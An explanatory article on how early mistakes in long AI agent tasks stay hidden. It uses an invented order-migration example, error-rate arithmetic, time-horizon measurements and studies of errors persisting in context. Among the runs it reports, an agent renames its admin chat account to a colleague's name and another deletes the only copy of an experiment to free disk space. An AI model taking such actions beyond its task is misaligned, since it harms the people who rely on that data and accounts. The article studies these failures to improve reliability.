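# Early errors in long AI agent tasks that surface only at completion or later

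## What an early error is, and when it becomes visible

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting and reading the result. People use agents to repair software, analyse scientific data, operate computers and move databases between systems, and a single task can take hundreds of actions. A mistake near the beginning may produce no warning, so the agent builds on it and hands over work that looks sound. People then discover the mistake only when the task is complete, or weeks later when they rely on the work.

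### Agents, steps and runs

A short definition of AI agents in common use is "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop", from Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a command line, a web browser or a database client. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results.

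One turn of the loop is a step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides each step into a thought, an action and an observation, in which the model reasons about what to do, issues a command and receives the result. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory update at the end of each step. All the steps in one attempt at a task make up a run, often called a trajectory in the literature. The runs that Rahman and colleagues collected averaged 28 steps on software repairs and 33 on command-line tasks, and the longest reached 200.

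The effects of a step end up in the context or the environment. The context is the text the model reads before each step: its instructions, its own earlier reasoning and commands, and their results. The model carries nothing else over between steps, so a belief that enters the context at step 12 is still there at step 13. Because the context has a size limit, in long runs the harness replaces older parts with a summary, or the agent keeps notes in a file and rereads them. The environment is everything the agent's actions can change, including files, databases and outside services.

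An agent's context may not match its environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying the flight is booked, when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

### A shop moves its orders

In an invented example, a small shop asks an agent to move its orders from an old database to a new one, a job that takes 200 steps. The old database stores every amount as a whole number of cents, so a mug that sold for $12.50 appears as 1250. The new shop software uses dollars. At step 12 the agent looks at a few rows, sees whole numbers in a column named "amount", and writes in its plan that the amounts are in dollars. The mug is in one of those rows, and a price of $1,250 for a mug should have made the agent doubt its conclusion.

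At step 90 the agent runs the import. The import program copies 1250 as 1250.00 and prints a success message: 30,000 rows read, 30,000 written, none rejected. At step 150 the agent writes and runs tests that count the rows in both databases, look for empty fields, and compare the sum of all amounts in the old database with the sum in the new one. Every test passes. The comparison of sums passes because of the mistake, since converting the amounts would have made the sums differ. At step 200 the agent reports that the job is done.

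The shop switches to the new database on the evening of the 20th. It takes in about $2,000 a day, and new orders are recorded correctly. At the end of the month, the owner opens the sales report. It lists the twenty days of imported orders at a hundred times their value and the ten days of new orders at their true value, so the total is $4,020,000 instead of $60,000.

### Fault, error and failure

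Engineers had terms for such sequences long before AI agents existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A dormant fault produces an error only when some input or condition activates it. That error can cause others as the computation continues, and it becomes a failure when it reaches the service the user receives. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the bad value or never needs it.

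In the shop example, the fault is the assumption at step 12. It stays dormant while the agent installs software and sets up accounts. The import then activates it and puts wrong amounts in the new database, and the failure is the owner's report.

One could also say that the error begins at step 12 itself, because the context is part of the agent's state and now contains something false. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, which applies the older vocabulary to agents. They traced 95 failed runs to their origins, and in 71 the first thing to go wrong was the agent's knowledge of the task: a plan, a list of facts, or a belief about what a web page showed. Their view suits agents better, since a false belief can spread through many steps before it affects a file. It also explains why such errors pass ordinary integrity checks, which confirm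 that a stored item is intact but not that it is correct.

When one component fails, its failure becomes a fault in the components that depend on it. By the strict definition, the agent's service has already failed at step 200, because the database it hands over is wrong, but nobody is alerted. The database is then a dormant fault in the shop's bookkeeping until someone runs a report that covers the imported days. A long time can therefore pass between a failure and its discovery.

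Avižienis and colleagues call an error detected once a message or signal indicates its presence, and latent until then. Detection delay is how long the error stays latent, from when the agent makes the mistake to when someone notices it. This delay is naturally measured in steps during the run and in hours or days afterwards. For the shop, it is 188 steps followed by ten days. The assumption was also a silent error, one that produces no message or visible sign when the agent makes it.

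Most writing on agents uses "error" more loosely, to mean the wrong step itself. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way and keeps "failure" for the outcome of the run. In this usage, the earliest wrong step is the first mistake, and wrong steps that follow from an earlier one are inherited errors.

### During the run, at completion, in later use

The shop's mistake could have surfaced while the agent was still working, for example if it had printed a sample invoice at step 110 and found the mug at $1,250.00. Zhao and colleagues describe a real run of this type. At step 2, an agent tried to move into the folder of a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of the error came at step 23, when the version-control program could not save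 the work because the folder was not a repository.

The error in that run took longer to surface than most. Zhao and colleagues marked three moments in each of 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The medians were step 7, about step 12 and about step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Within a single run, the gap between the first two moments was typically one step, much smaller than the difference between their medians. The figure for the first visible sign leaves out runs in which no sign ever appeared, so it probably understates how long such errors stay hidden. The runs used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which have since had successors.

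Wang, Wen and colleagues instead measured the number of steps between the fault and its symptom, which they define as the step at which the agent delivers its wrong result or the run stops. A hint of the fault may have appeared earlier. They studied 88 failed runs, mostly short ones on question-answering tasks. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom followed a median of 5.5 steps later, and at most 126. A language model labelled the runs and no human checked its labels, but the step it marked as the fault's origin was within one step of existing human labels in 59% of the runs.

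The next chance to discover an error comes at completion, when somebody compares the finished work with the task. A reviewer who compared ten imported orders with their printed receipts would have found the shop's mistake in a minute. The errors a reviewer catches depend on where they look. Wang, Wen and colleagues retell a run in a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited for 81 turns until the run ended. The missing copy and server are obvious at completion. The renamed account is easier to miss, and in a real company it might have kept confusing people for weeks.

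The last occasion for an early error to become visible is later use, which for the shop was the month-end report. Such an error can surface late without making the task fail. In a worse case found by Rahman and colleagues, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project built correctly and the run counted as solved, so a definition that starts from failed tasks would miss it. Finding this kind of damage took a separate safety audit of every run, including the solved ones.

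Neither set of timings can show how long errors stay hidden once work is in use. Both studies used benchmark tasks in isolated test environments and stopped timing when the run ended.

### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose the old database had contained a note, left over from an earlier version, saying that amounts were in dollars, and the agent's sample had contained only expensive furniture. The belief at step 12 would then have been false but reasonable, and Rahman and colleagues would not count it as a mistake. Their annotators marked a step as wrong only if the agent committed to something, the commitment was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it led away from a solution. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused a run to fail, has a similar rule that favors the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly.

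*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which replacing the agent's action with the ideal action, then letting the run continue, would lead to success. The definition assumes an oracle that can supply the ideal action at any step, and it disregards what the agent knew. Step 12 is therefore decisive however sensible the agent's guess was, because the oracle's action would account for the cents.

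The evidence rule is the fairer way to judge an agent, but the oracle rule is more useful to someone who has to repair the work. Under the evidence rule, the first mistake might move to step 110, where the agent accepts an invoice that lists a desk lamp at $4,000, but the repair still has to go back to the assumption. The line between the rules is also unclear, because the agent could have settled the question by checking the old shop's price page, and failing to check may itself be the mistake. Zhao and colleagues, who labelled their runs in hindsight, treat acting on an unverified assumption as a separate cause. It accounted for 30.7% of deciding errors, more than any other cause.

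How early an error occurs and how long it stays hidden are independent measurements. If an agent deletes the wrong table at step 12 and gets a "table not found" message at step 13, the error is early and may be serious, but the detection delay is one step. The delay can also be long for an error that isn't early, as when an auditor finds a mistake from step 195 a year later.

It is harder to tell when a design choice became an error. Suppose the agent gives the new database a single currency because the shop sells only in the United States, and a year later the shop opens to customers in Germany. Reports that add euros to dollars now give wrong totals. If the owner had mentioned the German plans in the brief, the choice was a fault from the start, dormant until the first order in euros. If nobody had mentioned them, the database met its requirements until those requirements changed. Avižienis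 and colleagues accept that such judgments are open to dispute. A system can comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the fault lies in the specification. People often recognise a bad decision as a fault only after something has failed.

Other failures have no single turning point. An agent might skip a few orders with an unusual date format, merge two customers who share a name, and round some discounts the wrong way, leaving the books unbalanced. Correcting any one of these errors would not balance them, so the oracle test returns no step. *FALAT* (2026) extends the test to find the smallest set of steps that, corrected together, would give the right result. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs. These runs still have an earliest wrong step, but correcting it alone would not have prevented the failure.

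Even where a turning point exists, the earliest wrong step may come before it. In 37 of their 88 runs, Wang, Wen and colleagues placed the error's origin before the step that human annotators had called decisive, with a median gap of three steps. Usually, a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption, and the "decisive" step acted on it.

### What accumulates during the delay

The cost of a late discovery comes from the work that has come to rest on the error in the meantime. For the shop it grows like this:

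| When someone notices | What rests on the assumption by then |
|---|---|
| Step 13 | One line in the agent's plan |
| Step 110 | The import script and 30,000 imported orders |
| Step 200 | Also the tests, and the agent's report that the job is done |
| End of the month | Also ten days of trading in the same table, and any refund or purchase based on the wrong figures |

Most of the damage builds up at a few steps. Between steps 13 and 89 the agent mainly installs software, and almost nothing it does depends on what the amounts mean, so finding the error at step 80 would be little worse than finding it at step 13. Detection delay is therefore only a rough guide to damage. In the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced, agents reused the faulty state a good deal before the end. A typical run had five recorded links between the error's origin and its symptom, and the error stayed within one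 kind of state in only 10 of the 95 runs. It commonly passed from a belief to a message to another agent, and then to an action.

Delay can also make the obvious repair harmful, apart from any consequences that can no longer be undone. Until the evening of the 20th, a single command dividing every amount by 100 would have corrected the shop's database. Ten days later, the same command would also cut every new order to a hundredth of its value, so somebody first has to work out which orders came from the import.

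## How small error rates add up over many steps

The shop's agent made one mistake in 200 steps, not counting the wrong steps that followed from it. A person who was right 99.5% of the time would seem careful, but this one mistake spoiled the accounts. Much of the trouble comes from the length of the task, and a short formula gives a first estimate of how much.

### The formula and its premises

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the task succeeds only if every step is right. The agent then completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. Solving pⁿ = s for n gives the length of the longest task it can complete with probability s, which is n = ln(s)/ln(p).

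| Chance that a step is right | Success over 100 steps | Success over 200 steps | Steps at an even chance | Steps at an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 13% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 82% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 98% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate makes the feasible task about ten times as long. Requiring a higher chance of success makes it much shorter. An agent with a 99.9% success rate per step has a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, but the task can be only about 10 steps long if the agent must have a 99% chance of completing it.

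Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularized this argument in talks during 2023, applying it to tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. If each token has a fixed chance of making the answer unacceptable, and the model can never recover, long answers almost always go wrong. LeCun concluded that such models were doomed without a major redesign. That conclusion was wrong, because models that still produce one token at a time have since progressed from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take many hours. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate. It also assumes that errors are independent, every step carries the same risk, and the agent never recovers.

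Errors tend to cluster in the same runs, because an agent that has misread its instructions is likely to be wrong at many steps, and the mistakes already in its context influence what it does next. For a given average error rate, this makes error-free runs more common than the formula for independent errors predicts. For example, an agent that makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the other half has an average of 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of the predicted 37%.

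The risk also varies from step to step. Most of the shop's migration was routine. Suppose that 199 of the steps each succeed 99.99% of the time, and the decision about the amounts succeeds 70% of the time. The whole job then succeeds 69% of the time, and adding another 200 routine steps would lower that to 67%. Someone who assumed that every step was equally risky would square the 69% and predict 47% for the longer job.

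When a command fails with an error message, agents often correct it at the next step. If an agent repairs nine in ten of its mistakes before they do harm, a 1% error rate is effectively 0.1%, and the chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But an agent has no reason to go back to a silent error, one that produces no message. The formula therefore fits silent errors better than errors in general, if p is the chance that a step introduces no silent error.

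### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula doesn't cover what happens after the first mistake. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how many more mistakes could follow when a program learns by copying an expert. An example is a driving program trained on recordings of a human driver, which errs with probability ε in the situations the human meets. If it drifts off the road, it faces a situation missing from the recordings, and in the worst case it errs at every remaining step.

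A first mistake at step t of a T-step task can make that step and every later one wrong, for a total of T − t + 1 wrong steps. If the error rate is ε per step, the expected number of wrong steps in this worst case is roughly εT²/2, and Ross and Bagnell's formal bound is εT². Doubling the length of the task can therefore quadruple the expected number of wrong steps. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, a run would average 0.1 wrong steps if errors were unrelated and about 5 in the worst case. Three quarters of those 5 come from first mistakes in the first half of the task, because more steps follow them.

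Growth becomes linear again if the program trains on expert demonstrations of what to do in the situations its own actions lead to, and if single mistakes are recoverable. A mistake is recoverable if an expert who took over right after it would lose at most a fixed amount, u, compared with never having made it. The bound is then uεT. The value of u is small for a car that drifts onto the edge of the road, because it can steer back, but may be large for a silent error, because even an expert who took over the shop's migration might read a tidy plan and carry on with it.

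### Time horizons

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing agents because one agent may do in three commands what another does in thirty. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) timed human experts on software and research tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of each agent's success rate against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, and the agent usually works several times faster than the person.

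Time horizons have since become too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Measurement was still difficult in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

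The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one correction lowers the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

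The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Benchmark tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and Google.

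### Half-lives and falling risk

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied the compounding formula to METR's results, measuring task length in minutes of human work instead of steps. In this model an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of human work is the same no matter how much it has already completed. Its 50% horizon is therefore like a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long.

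If an agent's hazard, its chance of failing per unit of task length, is constant, its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.5. The exact ratio is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322. Ord compared this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and judged it close enough for noisy data. GPT-5 fits less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists its horizons as 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Human results don't fit a constant hazard either. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which predicts 6% success at twelve hours, but their success rate there was still above 20%.

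Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^κ). The parameter λ sets the overall level of risk and κ its direction. The hazard is constant when κ is 1, falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1, and rises when κ is above 1. Every AI model came out below 1, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. (GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 would correspond to a κ of about 0.67.)

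Hamilton's result changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord concluded that agents probably have no half-life and that their risk of failure falls during a task. If so, the risk is highest in the opening steps and lower for an agent that gets through them.

The Weibull fits METR's data no better than the curve METR already used. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve fit better for seven of the 14 language models. The choice of curve matters little near 50% reliability but a great deal at high reliability. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50%, a constant hazard implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a Weibull with κ = 0.6 implies 37 seconds. Someone handing over a shop's accounts needs to know these high-reliability horizons, which Ord calls "deeply uncertain".

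### Why the curve cannot settle the matter

Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026) showed that Ord's revised conclusion does not follow from METR's curve. The curve compares different tasks, each with a single length, so a change along it may reflect the mix of tasks rather than what happens within any one task.

Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure in every hour and the other half carry 5%. The overall success rate is 72.5% for one-hour tasks, 57.6% for two-hour tasks and 49.1% for three-hour tasks. Treating those figures as the progress of a single task gives a risk of 27.5% in the first hour, 20.5% in the second and 14.8% in the third. The risk appears to fall, even though it is constant in every task, because hard tasks make up a smaller share of the successes as length increases. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

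Zhao proves that the problem affects METR's own type of curve, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. When β is 1 or less, which is the case whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mix of constant-hazard tasks reproduces the curve exactly. More generally, tasks with any internal κ of at least β can produce the same curve, so the curve gives only a lower limit for κ. Hamilton's fits also give only a lower limit. When Zhao simulated constant-hazard tasks of varied difficulty, a Weibull fit returned a κ of 0.53.

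Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks lasting from 90 minutes to 3 hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of a given length had a 50% success rate, two runs of the same task would both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solved half the tasks and never solved the others, both runs would succeed half the time. The agreement between runs therefore shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

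Zhao uses that agreement to estimate κ. Requiring success in two runs doubles the accumulated risk, and so does lengthening a single task by the right amount. With a constant hazard, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If risk rises during a task with κ = 2, the equivalent single task is 1.4 hours long, and if risk falls with κ = 0.5, it is four hours long. In general, the equivalent task is 2^(1/κ) times as long as the original, so κ can be estimated from the distance between the curve for one success and the curve for two.

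Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of falling risk in any of the main analyses. Runs launched together can agree because they share a fault, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. The interval then lay entirely on the side of rising risk for all five leading models in the older release and three of five in the newer one. This finding is fragile, because in the newer release it disappears for every leading model when the analysis keeps only tasks with measured human times.

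### The same steps in a longer task

Even the estimate from repeated runs assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. Final outcomes seldom show whether it is true, because as long as success falls with task length, a single declining curve can fit all the results, whatever happened early in the long tasks. Testing the assumption requires examining the runs partway through.

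For this purpose, Zhao built a task in which the model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other, so 3 becomes 7 if the entries are 2 and 1. Every result is a single digit, and a program can check each one. The first half of the 48-step version is the same as the 24-step version, except that the lists in the prompt are longer. Zhao ran four experiments, each with 100 new instances and eight runs per instance at each length, and recorded the hypotheses and tests in advance. The first three used Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the fourth used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

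| Experiment | Steps in the two versions | Fall in the share of runs with all shared steps right, when the task is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 24 and 48 | 15.5 percentage points |
| Replication, two settings for randomness | 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended at step 24, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The replication with less randomness also included a 36-step version. In the replication, the share of runs that got the first 24 steps right fell by 9.4 percentage points when the task was extended from 24 steps to 36, and by another 3.4 points when it was extended from 36 to 48.

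To find the cause, the third experiment included prompts with lists of 48 entries that asked for only the first 24 results. The longer lists alone lowered accuracy by 11.5 points. Asking for more results lowered it by 1.3 points, which could be chance, and a small effect of the wording in the other direction accounted for the rest of the difference. The longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far less than the lengths at which researchers usually study models losing track of their input. But the models also wrote longer answers, and the experiment could not separate the effect of longer input from that of longer answers. On the second model, the longer lists lowered accuracy by about 17 points and the request for more results by about 11. Some of its runs gave no readable answer, but even if all of those had been right on the shared steps, the total fall would have been at least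 22.8 points.

The prefix assumption therefore failed in all four experiments, and curves built from final outcomes can show risk rising faster than it does within a run. Risk also rose within these runs. In the pilot, the share of runs that were correct through step 48 was about 50 percentage points lower than the first half would predict if the risk per step had stayed constant. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task.

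The experiments give only weak support to the idea that the shop's agent misread the amounts at step 12 because it had the whole migration in front of it. They tested two small models on one artificial task without tools. On Qwen3-8B, nearly all the extra failures came at the end of the shared steps. With the less random setting, the first six steps were no harder in the long version.

### Success rates in *Beyond pass@1*

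In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how length affects success on tasks closer to ordinary work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally into four groups by how long they would take a person. Agents built on ten open models attempted each task three times under each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed attempts. With the simpler harness, the average success rate on a single attempt, or pass@1, was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks.

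The type of work mattered as much as the length of the task. Between the shortest and longest time bands, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length may need 15 to 25. Agents read faster than people, so human time can overstate the number of chances an agent has to make a mistake.

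In Khanal and colleagues' tests of ten models, success drops steeply at first as tasks get longer and then levels off, as would happen with a mix of easy and hard tasks. If a model's success rate on short tasks is p, the compounding formula predicts p² for tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and p⁴ for tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, which they treat as equivalent to four short ones. Six models did worse than p² in the first band, but eight did better than p⁴ in the second. These results do not support their conclusion that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts, which they attribute to agents persisting in their errors. They cite Qwen3 30B, which scored 22.2% in the longer band against a predicted 33.0%, but it was one of only two models that did not exceed the prediction there.

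Success on short tasks was also a poor predictor of success on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B had nearly the same success rate on the shortest tasks, 75.8% and 74.7%, but on the longest tasks Qwen's rate was 34.3% and Llama's was 54.5%, so no formula based only on short-task success could predict both.

Each task had three to six subtasks, ordered from easiest to hardest. The result most relevant to early errors is that more attempts ended before completing the first subtask when tasks were longer. The share rose from 1% in the shortest band to 25% in the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. Long tasks may be harder from the outset, as in Zhao's experiments, although the first subtasks here were different pieces of work. Limits on steps and tokens could also have cut off some of the longer attempts.

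Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks into short segments and restarting the agent for each. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. But that estimate counts only one segment. If four segments must all succeed and nobody checks the work between them, the success rate falls to 74.5%, which is lower than for the undivided task. Zhao's restart worked because the model received a value known to be correct.

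### Which errors last to the end

If each later step has probability d of revealing a mistake, a mistake at step m of an n-step run stays hidden to the end with probability (1 − d)^(n − m). With d at 2%, a mistake at step 10 of 100 has a 16% chance of staying hidden through the remaining 90 steps, while a mistake at step 90 has an 82% chance because only ten steps remain. If mistakes were equally likely at every step, 8% of those still hidden at the end would come from the first fifth of the run and 38% from the last fifth.

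If every step had the same chance of exposing an error, most errors still hidden in finished work would be recent ones. The shop's mistake, with 188 steps after it, would have had a 2% chance of staying hidden to the end. But the chance of detection was close to zero at almost every step, because neither the routine steps nor the agent's own tests could expose the mistake.

A more realistic model separates mistakes that later steps can reveal from mistakes that they can't. Suppose that one mistake in ten is of the second kind, and that each later step has a 2% chance of revealing any given mistake of the first kind. Among mistakes made at step 90 of 100 and still hidden at the end, 12% are ones that no later step could have revealed. The share is 41% for mistakes made at step 10 of 100, and 83% for those made at step 12 of 200. The longer the run continues after a mistake, the more likely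 it is that a mistake still hidden at the end is one that the run could not have revealed. The shop's agent could have run a thousand more steps of the same kind without finding its error, but a single sample invoice would have exposed it.

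## Wrong assumptions that stay in the agent's context and memory

The shop's agent wrongly assumed at step 12 that the amounts were in dollars, and it was still using that assumption at step 200. An error can last that long without any new mistake in reasoning because the agent treats its own earlier text as evidence.

### How a guess becomes a fact

At step 12 the agent has some reason to think the amounts are in dollars and some reason to doubt it, but it writes only "amounts are in dollars" in its plan. At step 13 the model reads that line alongside the owner's instructions and the output of real commands, and nothing marks it as a guess.

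*Beyond Memory* (2026) proposes that agents instead carry forward an explicit belief state, b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t), the probability that the world is in state s at step t given the history h_t of the agent's actions and observations. Suppose the column name alone makes the agent 90% sure that amounts are in dollars rather than cents. It then sees a mug listed at 1250. If a shop that records dollars has a 0.1% chance of such an entry and a shop that records cents has a 10% chance, Bayes' rule cuts the probability of dollars from 90% to 8%. An agent that has written only "amounts are in dollars" has no probability to update, and it may explain the entry as a bulk order.

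Later evidence seems to support the belief. The totals in the two databases match at step 150, and an agent that expects dollars takes this as a sign that the import worked. Evidence against a false belief is often available too. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues traced, evidence in the run contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

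A model seems especially likely to be misled by an error in a plainly stated conclusion. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model received worked solutions with a planted error. When the error was in the last step, which stated the answer, accuracy fell from 82% to 29%. An error in the reasoning just before that step made no measurable difference. Some experiments that plant errors may therefore mainly measure how readily a model copies an answer.

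Repeated mistakes lower accuracy further. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 10–42% after one earlier mistake in the context and by 24–62% after five. The planted mistakes were chosen at random from multiple-choice options, so the models were not just repeating answers they were already likely to give. Their confidence also rose when the context contained an answer, even a wrong one.

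Finally, the evidence behind the belief disappears from the context. Suppose the shop agent's context fills up at step 70, and the harness replaces the first 60 steps with a summary. The summary keeps the line about dollars because later steps need it, but drops the sample rows that included the mug. The agent could query the old database again, but it no longer has a reason to.

*Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) tested this by secretly altering an agent's working memory. When the alteration came right after the agent made its plan, the agent followed the false plan to the end because it had not yet gathered any evidence to compare it with. When the alteration changed a fact the agent had established several steps earlier, the agent often noticed because the search results behind the fact were still in the conversation. After a reset cleared the conversation, the agent had nothing to check the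 fact against. An agent's own mistakes are probably harder to catch than these planted ones. The shop agent's earlier reasoning, for example, agrees with its false belief, so even a complete history would not contain the correct fact.

### The running-sum experiments

A wrong belief can persist even if the agent handles every later step well. Mistakes in the context may also cause unrelated mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. The model receives a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. The model needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary, and the sequence of words gives it the plan, so it only has to carry the plan out.

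They ran seven open models from the Qwen3 family and Google's Gemma 3 family, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and had them answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. By the compounding formula, that corresponds to an average success rate of at most about 95.5% per turn. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping track of the total.

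Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so errors carried over in the total could not explain the decline. Two possible causes were the growing length of the context and the growing number of mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

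A long history did not make larger models less accurate, but errors in that history did. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history had no errors, and their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. This may be because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a series of errors is most likely to continue with another error.

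Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to pursue correct answers instead of likely continuations. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reason anew each turn. The researchers found no references to earlier answers in the models' reasoning. A model that ignores the previous total can reach the new one only by adding up all the words again, which it could do here because they were all still in the context. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same benefit, as Gemma 3 models still got worse when their history contained errors.

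Asking the models to recheck the total on every turn helped the Gemma 3 models early on, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Removing old history worked better. Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and smaller windows gave better results. This suits a running sum, in which each total depends only on the last total and the new word. But in a migration, an agent that discards its early steps may lose instructions and findings that later steps need. A short window also can't repair a total that is already wrong, because the model continues from it.

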